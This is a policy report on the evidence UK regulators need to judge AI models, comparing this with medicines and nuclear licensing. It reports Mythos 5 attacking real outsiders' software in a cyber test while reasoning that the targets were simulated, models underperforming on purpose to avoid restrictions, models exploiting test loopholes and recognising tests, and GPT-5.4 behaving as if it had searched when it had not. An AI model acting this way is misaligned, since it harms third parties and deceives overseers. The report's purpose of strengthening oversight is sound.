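
### What the ICO found in recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO learned more about bias in recruitment by auditing companies that make or supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job applicants. The companies took part voluntarily. ICO staff read their design documents and policies and interviewed their technical experts. The ICO made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part.

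Many of the companies tested for bias and corrected problems they found. But one supplier had not formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on it being "at least better than random". Another had no bias tests of its own and used an outside organisation that tested only with artificial data. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, so they could help an employer discriminate even if their scores were fair.

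Several suppliers guessed applicants' ethnicity and gender, often from their names, and then used the guesses to check for bias. The ICO concluded that guesses of this kind were not accurate enough. A simple calculation shows why. Take the tool that selects 30% of one group and 21% of another, and suppose the groups are the same size. If the supplier puts one person in five from each group into the wrong group, regardless of whether the tool selected them, the rates it measures will be:

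- (80% × 30) + (20% × 21) = 28.2%
- (80% × 21) + (20% × 30) = 22.8%

The measured ratio is 0.81, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it. Collecting more applications would not fix the error, because the labels would still be wrong. A regulator that received only the ratio could not detect the mislabelling.

The supplier could ask applicants for their ethnicity, but it needs a lawful reason to process such sensitive information. The ICO suggested an optional survey after the recruitment process. This is better than guessing, although the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

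In these cases the suppliers held the evidence, or should have, and the ICO saw it only after the tools were in use. A duty to test for bias before sale would probably have helped, especially with the supplier that had skipped formal accuracy tests. Many of these suppliers had built their own tools, so they could have done this testing themselves. But the tools were specialised, so a law that covered only frontier models would not have applied to them.

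The ICO left generative AI, including chatbots and tools that draft job adverts, out of these audits, so the results don't show how well employers or suppliers check a general-purpose model they use to rank CVs.

### The language models that summarised care records

Language models can also be biased without selecting or rejecting anyone. Social workers in England have begun to use AI to summarise case notes, and a summary can influence how much help a person gets. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), tested whether models describe men and women differently when their needs are the same.

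Rickman took real care records for 617 older people from a London council and made a second version of each with the person's gender changed. Language models then summarised both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. Because the two records in a pair described the same needs, any consistent difference between their summaries came from how the model responded to gender. This method avoids having to decide who is really suitable or in need.

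Google's Gemma model showed the largest differences. It used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men and tended to play down women's needs. In one pair of summaries, it described a man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, but described the same person as independent despite her limitations when the gender was changed to female. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any of the study's measures.

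Rickman measured the language of the summaries rather than decisions about care, so the study does not show that any woman received less care. It also did not test the products that councils had bought, which may use other models or more detailed instructions. But the difference between Gemma and Llama 3 shows that the choice of model can affect how serious a summary makes a woman's needs sound, which is useful to a council choosing a product.

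This evidence came from confidential records that Google and Meta did not have, and from a comparison that an outside researcher designed, so nobody appears to have been hiding it. Regulators such as the ICO and the Care Quality Commission, which assesses councils' adult social care, could read the study when it came out in August 2025, more than a year after both companies released their models.

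Before releasing Gemma, Google could have written realistic care notes, changed the person's gender and compared the summaries. A legal duty to test for bias might have revealed the problem earlier if it had required this kind of comparison. A general duty to test for dangerous capabilities would not have revealed it, and no developer can test every task that a council, hospital or employer might give its model.

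Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. But an overall result like the one Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5.5 cannot show whether a model plays down women's needs when it summarises English care records. A council could test this by repeating Rickman's comparison on its own records, using the same product and instructions as its social workers. It would have to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model.

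## What evidence does a regulator need to judge unpredictable behaviour?

A regulator needs to know how often a model's unpredictable failures are likely to happen, and what would stop one from doing serious damage. A customer service assistant may answer correctly thousands of times and then invent a refund policy. An agent may work properly for weeks and then delete files that its user wanted to keep. Such failures are harder to test for than bias, because a tester can choose in advance which groups of people to compare for bias, but nobody knows beforehand what a model will unexpectedly do wrong or how often.

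### Ability, tendency and safeguards

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that capability tests measure what a model can do, while alignment tests have to establish whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity. Other tests measure how hard it is for someone to get round a model's safeguards.

| Question | Useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Its best results on hard tasks, with good tools and its safeguards off | A low score may mean that the testers did not try hard enough |
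| What does it tend to do? | How often it misbehaves over many realistic runs | Rare failures may not appear, and the model may recognise the test |
| How well do its safeguards hold? | How much time and skill attackers need to defeat them | Someone may invent a better attack later |

A single success is enough to prove that a model has an ability, as when GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest practice network. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, because a better-equipped tester might have succeeded.

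A tendency is a rate, so testers have to run the model many times and count how often the behaviour occurs. They usually report a safeguard's strength as the effort needed to defeat it. AISI found that the time needed to defeat biological safeguards rose from minutes to hours, which shows that the attack had become harder but not impossible.

Regulators differ in which of these kinds of evidence they need most. The MHRA mainly needs to know how a diagnostic tool tends to behave, while Ofcom mainly needs to know how well an image generator's safeguards work. Neither can learn this from a high score on a medical exam or a drawing test.

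### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a developer tests a model 1,000 times for some dangerous behaviour and never sees it. If the model's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 1,000 clean results would be about 1 in 23,000, so the developer can safely rule out a rate that high. But the developer can't rule out a rate of 0.1%, which would give 1,000 clean results 37% of the time.

Statisticians usually draw the line at the failure rate that would give a clean result only 5% of the time. If p is the failure rate and n is the number of independent trials, that rate is the solution to:

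(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model completes a large number of trials, n, without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n at 95% confidence. A thousand trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. If people use the model ten million times a day, that could mean 30,000 failures a day.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at ten million uses |
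|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The figures in the table are upper limits, so the true failure rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show this. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with complications that have not happened yet, and some recommend reporting the upper limit instead of zero, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

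The number of failures also depends on what the tester counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a model's failure rate by its expected use, as the table does, but repeats the calculation for three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers. The second adds answers where the model should have refused but did not, and the third also adds gibberish.

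Agents make the problem worse because they take many steps to finish one task. If an agent had a 0.3% chance of a serious mistake at each step, and the steps were independent, it would make at least one such mistake in about 26% of 100-step tasks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which examines the evidence needed to certify such agents, notes that proving a very small failure rate by testing takes very many trials.

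If a model gives no harmful answers in a test of 520 prompts, the size of one well-known public test, the result is strong evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that this result is about 14 times more likely if the model's true rate of harmful answers is 0.5% than if it is 1%. The result is only 1.3 times more likely if the true rate is 0.05% than if it is 0.1%.

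### Counting trials that are not independent

The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that each trial is independent. A tester who runs 50 scenarios 20 times each has 1,000 results. But if a model that passes a scenario once nearly always passes it again, those results amount to only about 50 independent trials, and the upper limit is closer to 6% than 0.3%.

Published results can make this hard to check. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined a zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's was a count of challenges, each attempted 30 times. Google's Gemini report allowed 5 to 30 attempts at each challenge, depending on its complexity. None of these totals can be used directly in the rule, and a regulator cannot apply the rule at all to a 0% result if the developer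 doesn't say how many tests it ran. The audit selected one document per developer, so it does not show how common such reporting is.

### When real use differs from the test

The rule also holds only if the test resembles real use, which it often does not. Testers write difficult or hostile prompts, while most users ask ordinary questions in ways no tester thought of.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between test results and real behaviour an "evaluation gap". It drew on more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores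 on standard tests stayed about the same.

OpenAI has tried to close the gap by testing new models on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an older model and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic to test their predictions. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

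When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But its predictions of the actual rates for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

It also made one very large error, underestimating how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it happened in 35.2. This behaviour does little harm, but the same error about a dangerous behaviour would have badly misled a regulator. The researchers trace most of the error to differences between their simulation and the live product, which suggests that better engineering could reduce it.

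Better engineering would not solve the problem of very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a test of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of catching one.

A regulator could not easily run this kind of test itself, because the developer holds the conversations. The OpenAI researchers tried using a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead. Their predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. AISI or a regulator could therefore produce a rough forecast without the developer's help, though it would be less accurate than the developer's own.

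### Weak attempts to draw out a capability

A model may seem harmless because the testers were inexperienced, had poor tools or ran out of time. The results of red-teaming, where testers act as attackers, depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they complete and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks through red-teaming does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the testers had limited access. They also describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them a high score would lead to restrictions.

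Kaur shows how much the quality of an attempted attack matters. A team of attackers might succeed against 90% of badly protected models but only 10% of well-protected ones. Such a team is nine times more likely to fail against a new model if that model is well protected than if it is badly protected. To get equally strong evidence about a model's failure rate of 0.1%, a developer would need around 4,400 clean results from an ordinary set of prompts. If the team would break into 90% of models however good their protection was, its failure would not be evidence of good protection.

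A regulator should ask who tested the model and how long they had. METR, for example, had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, but a determined attacker may later spend much longer on it.

### Tools, permissions and updates

A deployer can change what a model is able to do without changing the model itself, by connecting it to the internet, a customer database or a payment system and letting it act without asking a person first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a safeguard may never have been tested with the permissions and components that the deployer uses. If a developer tested its model as a chatbot and a bank then lets it move money, the developer's results provide little information about the risk of a wrong payment.

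The format of a test can change the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that safety scores differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on whether the model chose from a list of answers or wrote its own. The software that turns a model into an agent could also reduce safety if it broke up the structure of the original task, though some of this software made little difference. The reduction in safety varied widely among the six models tested, so a regulator can't apply a standard correction.

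Developers also keep changing models after release. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour weekly and found that the typical rate varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, though the largest changes came with new models. Some of the variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A test report that identifies a model only by name may therefore describe a product that has since changed.

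### When the model recognises the test

Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder since their first report in January 2025. Models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until people were using the model.

OpenAI's researchers measured how recognisable the company's tests are by giving GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asking it to sort the tests from the real conversations. It correctly labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the conventional tests, and mislabelled only 5.38% of real conversations as tests. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

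A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. Williams and colleagues found mentions of being tested in the model's written reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In their tests based on real conversations, the rates of these mentions were close to those in actual use, so a regulator has good reason to prefer such tests where the developer can run them.

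### How AISI replayed its July incident

AISI's investigation of its own test incident shows how these limits combine. That month, Claude Mythos 5 was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, when it attacked a stranger's software project, its reasoning described the people involved as part of the exercise.

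An obvious explanation is that the model made an honest mistake and would have stopped if it had known the truth. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the worst run:

1. They went back to the point just before the model submitted its code.
2. They produced a summary of its work so far, as agents often do when a task gets too long for their memory.
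3. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, saying in various ways that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real.
4. They let the model continue in a simulation, so that nothing reached the real internet.
5. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. By the same 3 ÷ n rule, its chance of stopping in that situation is unlikely to be above 12%. Yet with only about four clarifications, its answers described the attack as harmful and outside the rules more often than not. A regulator that tested Mythos 5 by asking it questions would therefore have received sensible answers, even though the model went on to attack.

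The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in three of 25 runs. The instruction clearly helped, but with so few runs the true attack rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. In ordinary use, such an instruction would usually come from the developer or user, not a summary, and the model might follow it more reliably in that case.

Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 probably engages in a form of "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave about whether the target was a real person, and all of them supported the conclusion that the person was simulated. In some answers, Mythos 5 treated the 2026 date as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although Anthropic had released it in June of that year. The researchers suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them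 finish the task. They could not check this because even AISI did not have enough information about how Anthropic trained the model.

### Whether newer models behave better

The AISI team also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. It counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and looked at the models' reasoning to see why they stopped when they did.

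| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
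| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The rate for Astra is slightly above the 29.2% that AISI published in September. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it reached its memory limit.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better. Anthropic may have fixed the problem, but the newer models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test more often.

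Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its commands were made up. It may have attacked more freely because it had concluded that nobody could be hurt, so the 32% may overstate what it would do in real life. But Mythos 5 wrongly decided that its real targets were simulated, and OpenAI found reasoning about simulations in 0.76% of its own staff's real work with a model. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are fake.

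The two scores of zero also deserve different levels of trust. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was against the rules or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because something got in its way, so GPT-5.5 might attack where the obstacles were smaller. The replays of the July incident began with an attack already under way, and GPT-5.5 often continued it while Opus 5.5 never did. These results are not directly comparable with the zeros, because the replays counted preparing an attack as continuing it. But a regulator that saw only the zeros would have thought the two models equally safe.

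Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, but that does not rule them out. If the runs were all independent, the upper limit on its attack rate is 1%. However, they consisted of 100 scenarios, each run three times, and if the repeats added no information, the limit is 3%. These limits apply only to cybersecurity exercises like AISI's, and the researchers make no claim about how the models behave in other work.

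AISI published these results on 23 October. It had not tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, and reportedly had not tested Opus 5.5 either, so the evidence came out seven weeks after one model's release and a month after the other's.

### What imperfect tests are good for

A developer could reply that these limits do not justify less testing. A failure found in a test is real even if the test was unrepresentative, and the developer can often fix it before release. For example, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after AISI reported weaknesses. Williams and colleagues found that an automated check of simulated conversations would have revealed the browser-as-calculator habit in GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, before OpenAI released it.

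Kaur similarly argues that a safety test that finds no harm can still be informative, though critics are right that many tests are too small or too narrow. If a type of harm occurs in 1% of responses, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of missing it. Many of the mistakes that worry the FCA or the Care Quality Commission, such as a misquoted interest rate or an omission from a care summary, could be common enough for a test of this size to catch.

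This reply is convincing for failures that are common or easy to provoke. It is weaker for rare catastrophes. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 prompts without a failure provide little evidence once the failure rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. A fix can also cover fewer cases than it appears to. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people got round safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. After a developer reports a fix, a regulator should ask for tests that the developer did not use while making it.

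### What to ask for beyond a pass mark

A regulator that receives only a pass mark cannot tell which of these problems apply. It should ask for:

- the design of the tests, including how many different situations they covered, how often the testers repeated each one, what counted as a failure and whether the safeguards were on
- the failures, including near misses, with the model's reasoning and any sign that it recognised the test
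- the exact version of the model, with its system prompt and safeguards, and a list of what has changed since the tests
- the conditions of use, meaning the tools, permissions, users and number of uses that the deployer expects
- the plan for monitoring after release, including how many cases someone will check and what would make the company restrict or withdraw the model.

The developer has most of the first three, but the regulator will usually need the deployer's answers on the last two as well.

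Suppose a British bank wants to use a model to answer 20,000 customers a day. The developer reports no seriously wrong answers in 1,000 tests, but that result is compatible with as many as 60 a day at the bank. The bank then runs a five-day trial with 100,000 customers. If it checks every conversation and finds no serious errors, the upper limit falls to less than one a day. If it checks only 2,000 conversations chosen at random and finds none, the limit is 30 a day. The FCA could ask the bank for these figures before it expands the service, and again when the developer updates the model. It would also need to know whether the people or software checking the conversations would recognise a wrong answer.

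A live trial is reasonable when a bank can correct mistakes and compensate customers, but not for finding out how often an agent shuts down a hospital's computers. For the hospital, the regulator would need evidence that the agent lacks the permissions to shut them down, or that a person has to approve the command first.

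## How do medicines and nuclear regulators get safety evidence before approval?

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in Britain must first give the MHRA its evidence, and the MHRA can refuse approval. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), then ONR's permission at several stages before the reactor starts. Either regulator can withhold approval until the company provides enough information, but no British regulator has this power over developers of general-purpose AI models.

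### How the MHRA learns about a drug

Britain adopted its system after the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale there in 1958, when no British law required anyone to check a medicine's safety before selling it. Many women took it for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around the world.

From 1964, a government committee reviewed new drugs under a voluntary scheme. It had no legal powers, much as AISI has none when it reviews AI models today. But the drug companies' trade associations had promised that their members would not sell a drug against the committee's advice, and AI developers have made no such promise to AISI. The Medicines Act 1968 then made a licence compulsory.

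The MHRA now starts receiving information years before a drug goes on sale. A company needs approval from the MHRA and a research ethics committee before it tests a new drug on people in Britain, so the MHRA knows about a trial before anyone knows the result. Since 28 April 2026, the organisation responsible for a trial has also had to register it publicly before recruiting the first participant or within 90 days of approval, whichever is sooner. It must publish a summary of the results within 12 months of the trial's end, according to the Health Research Authority's guidance, *Research transparency requirements for clinical trials*. Failing to do either is an offence unless the organisation has permission to delay or is exempt, according to the law firm Jones Day's summary, *UK clinical trials enter a new regulatory era* (2026).

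Trial registration makes missing results visible. If a company registers ten trials and publishes the results of six, anyone can ask what happened in the other four. AI developers do not have to register their safety tests, so nobody can check for unpublished results in the same way.

If the trials go well, the company applies for a marketing authorisation. It submits the results of laboratory and animal tests and human trials, and details of how it makes the drug. The MHRA's doctors, pharmacists and statisticians judge whether the drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks, for a stated condition and group of patients. They can ask for more evidence, narrow the permitted use or refuse the application.

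Even large trials miss rare side effects. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the 3 ÷ n rule gives an upper limit of one case in 1,000, or 1,000 cases among a million patients. Companies therefore have to keep looking for side effects after launch. *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* require a company to describe where it collects reports of individual cases, enters them in a safety database, looks for new patterns and writes regular safety reports. The ABPI, the industry's trade association, told companies' employees in its *Guidance notes on collection of drug safety information* (2013) to report every adverse event, whether or not it was serious or expected.

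Doctors and patients can also report side effects to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, so it does not depend on the company alone for evidence. No British regulator runs an equivalent scheme for general-purpose AI models.

### What GlaxoSmithKline knew about Seroxat

A regulator that can refuse a product may still miss important evidence about it. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold the antidepressant paroxetine in Britain as Seroxat. It was licensed for adults, and the official product information advised against giving it to children because nobody had established that it was safe or effective for them. But doctors may prescribe a medicine outside its licence. About 7,000 people under 18 were taking Seroxat when the MHRA learned of the danger in 2003, according to the legal blog Head of Legal, which examined the MHRA's investigation report.

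GSK and its predecessor, SmithKline Beecham, had tested paroxetine on young people for years. GSK's *Seroxat Article 31* (2004), a response to regulators' questions, covers placebo-controlled trials in which 738 children and adolescents took paroxetine and 647 took a placebo. Of these participants, 181 were in Study 329 and 276 were in Study 377.

The MHRA concluded that GSK had known since 1998 that paroxetine did not work for depression in children. In Study 377, the placebo had done better than the drug. An internal company document from 1998 recommended publishing the positive data from Study 329 and warned that stating that the drug had not been shown to work would be "commercially unacceptable". A GSK spokeswoman later said that the document was not consistent with the facts. A 2001 journal article presented Study 329 as evidence that paroxetine was effective for adolescents.

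The MHRA received new trial data on Seroxat at the end of May 2003, when GSK was planning to apply for a licence to treat children with it. Rosie Winterton, a health minister, said in a parliamentary answer that the data did not show that the drug helped young people with depression, and that self-harm and potentially suicidal behaviour were between 1.5 and 3.2 times as likely with Seroxat as with a placebo. The government's expert advisers reviewed the data and, in June, advised doctors not to use the drug for depression in anyone under 18. GSK had held some of this evidence for about five years before the MHRA received it.

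GSK said in its defence, according to Medical News Today, that it had run nine trials over eight years, that no participant had died by suicide, and that the increased risk became visible only when it looked at all the trials together. The last claim is plausible. If suicidal behaviour affected 3% of young people on the drug and 1% of those on a placebo, a trial the size of Study 329 would have about three cases on the drug and one on the placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all the participants in GSK's table, there would be about 22 cases against six. If the drug made no difference, a gap that large would have about a 1 in 100 chance of occurring.

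But only GSK could combine the results, because nobody else had all of them. If the MHRA had received each trial's results when the trial ended, it could have done the same calculation. The defence also does not explain why GSK waited to report that the drug had failed to help.

### Why nobody was prosecuted

The MHRA investigated GSK for more than four years. *No joy for MHRA but tighter rules for pharma following Seroxat probe* (Mansell, 2008) called it the largest inquiry of its kind in the UK. The investigation ended on 6 March 2008, when a minister told Parliament that government prosecutors saw "no realistic prospect of obtaining a conviction" (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2008).

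The problem was the wording of the law. Companies had to give regulators information relevant to a drug's benefits and risks, but the MHRA's lawyers thought this duty might apply only to a drug's "normal conditions of use", meaning the uses in its licence. Seroxat was not licensed for children, so a court might have decided that GSK had no duty to report what happened when children took it. GSK staff had also declined to be interviewed under caution.

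No court ever ruled on the question, but the blog Head of Legal argued that the lawyers had been too cautious. In its reading, European law required companies to report any information relevant to a drug's benefits and risks, and "normal" use could include how doctors actually used the drug.

Kent Woods, the MHRA's chief executive, said that GSK "could and should have reported this information earlier", according to Pharmafile's *New laws will oblige pharma to release data*. GSK (2008) replied that it had "acted properly and responsibly". Ministers promised to change British law and seek a change in European law.

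The rules are now much clearer. Under *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012*, a company that holds a drug's licence must give the regulator both positive and negative trial results "in all indications and populations", whether or not the licence covers them, as soon as reasonably practicable. It must also report data on use of the drug outside its licence. If the company runs a trial of the drug on children, it must submit the results within six months of the trial ending. These duties also cover trials abroad, which the British register does not.

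The case is a warning for anyone drafting a law on AI testing, because a general-purpose model has no licensed use. If a British law required developers to report only test results relevant to a model's intended use, a company that sold its chatbot as a writing assistant might withhold tests showing that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. Current medicines rules avoid this problem by requiring companies to report on uses they do not promote.

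### How ONR controls a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 bans anyone from operating a reactor without a nuclear site licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has wide discretion over whether to grant one and on what conditions, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) begins by examining the company as well as the reactor. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), an applicant needs a suitable site, enough money, and enough skilled staff to run the site safely. ONR may ask the applicant to operate for a time as if it already had the licence, so that inspectors can see whether its management works.

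The applicant must also understand its reactor, even if another company designed it. The designer can help, but the applicant's own staff must know enough to judge the designer's work and control any design changes. ONR expects the applicant to arrange for the designer to pass on the necessary knowledge. A British bank or hospital that uses an American AI model has no comparable duty.

A nuclear site licence usually comes with 36 standard conditions on subjects such as training, incidents, changes to the plant and regular safety reviews. Most set a goal and let the company decide how to meet it. Breaking a condition is an offence.

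After getting the licence, the company still needs ONR's permission to build the reactor and switch it on. ONR sets hold points, stages where work has to stop until ONR allows it to continue.

| Typical hold point | Evidence ONR asks for |
|---|---|
| Pouring the first concrete for buildings that matter to nuclear safety | A pre-construction safety report for the site |
| Bringing in nuclear fuel and testing the plant | Safety reports covering the tests and preparations for operation |
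| Starting the first chain reaction | A safety case for operating the reactor |
| Making a major change later | A safety case for the change |

The early hold points let ONR find mistakes while the company can still correct them cheaply, such as a weak foundation before a reactor is built on it. Hold points for an AI model might come before a large training run, before staff begin using the model and before release. A check only at release would have come too late to stop Anthropic's models from breaking into organisations during testing.

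If ONR finds a serious weakness in an application, it gives the company a chance to fix it and can then refuse the licence. The company cannot appeal against the decision, but it can ask ONR to review how it reached the decision or apply to a court for judicial review.

Applicants pay the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) for its costs, including the cost of advice before they apply. These payments fund specialist work, but applicants may still have to wait until ONR has staff available. Unlike AI developers, they cannot choose who assesses them.

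ONR also has few plants to supervise. The UK Government's *10th CNS UK national report* lists nine operating reactors at five sites. ONR can keep the same inspectors at each site for years, whereas an AI regulator might have to start again with a new model every few weeks.

### What goes into a safety case

Before each important step, the company writes a safety case, which sets out why it believes the plant will be safe. A safety case has three parts, as in this simplified example:

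- **Claim:** The reactor will shut down safely if its main cooling pumps fail.
- **Argument:** Either of two shutdown systems can stop the chain reaction. They have different designs and separate power supplies, so one fault should not disable both.
- **Evidence:** The company provides test results for each system, maintenance records and an analysis of possible faults.

The regulator has to check the argument as well as the evidence. Suppose tests show that each of a reactor's two shutdown systems fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the company assumes the failures are independent, it will calculate that both systems fail together once in a million attempts. But if a flood or a maintenance mistake would disable both once in 20,000 attempts, the reactor is about 50 times more likely to fail to shut down than the company thought, even though its test results were correct.

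A bank could use the same structure for an AI assistant. It might claim that the assistant cannot send money without a person's approval, and argue that the assistant can only fill in a payment form that an employee must authorise. The evidence would include the system's permissions and the results of attempts to get around them. To make this argument, the bank would not need to predict everything the model might try.

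A developer would find it much harder to show that a model would never attempt an attack, because the model might recognise the tests used as evidence. OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026, but it can release a model without a British regulator accepting them.

### How the Nimrod safety case failed

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. The Nimrod's safety case, finished in 2005, had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

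The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the Nimrod aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, while the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, according to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a government-commissioned inquiry. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he found that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so had treated the safety case mostly as paperwork.

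In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) described what went wrong with the Nimrod aircraft's safety case. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. It did not properly deal with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It did not address the lack of a fire suppression system where fuel could meet a hot pipe. Officials accepted it during a PowerPoint presentation "on a warm afternoon".

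Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. Many were so long that readers could not tell the serious hazards from the trivial ones. Consultants wrote some without seeing the equipment. Auditors tended to check whether the safety cases followed the right process, not whether their arguments were correct. He also warned that elaborate diagrams of claims and evidence could make a weak argument look convincing. A public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard many of the same complaints.

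Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases were "invaluable" if used properly. He recommended calling them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of trying to prove that the equipment was safe. He said they should be short, kept up to date, and written with help from the people who operated the equipment. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, and agreed to create an independent airworthiness authority (Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*).

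AI developers could easily repeat these mistakes. A developer that has spent months building a model and has set a release date has a strong reason to conclude that the model is safe. It also knows less than a hospital or bank does about what happens when staff there use the model. A regulator reading the developer's safety case would need to ask who had tried to disprove it, and would need experts who could spot a danger the developer had left out.

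### Does the comparison with AI work?

The medicines and nuclear regimes depend on conditions that frontier AI only partly meets.

| Condition | Medicines | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard is clear | Harm to patients from a product with stated uses | Mainly a release of radiation from a particular plant | Clear for some dangers, such as help with weapons, but not for most uses |
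| Experts accept the tests | Controlled trials on patients | Engineering analysis, inspections and operating records | Good tests of some abilities, but weak tests for rare failures |
| The regulator has expertise | Yes, at the MHRA | Yes, at ONR | AISI has experts but is not a regulator |
| The regulator can refuse | Yes | Yes | No regulator can stop a general-purpose model's release on safety grounds |
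| The product stays much the same | Mostly, and important changes need approval | Mostly, and ONR controls important changes | No, developers often update models |

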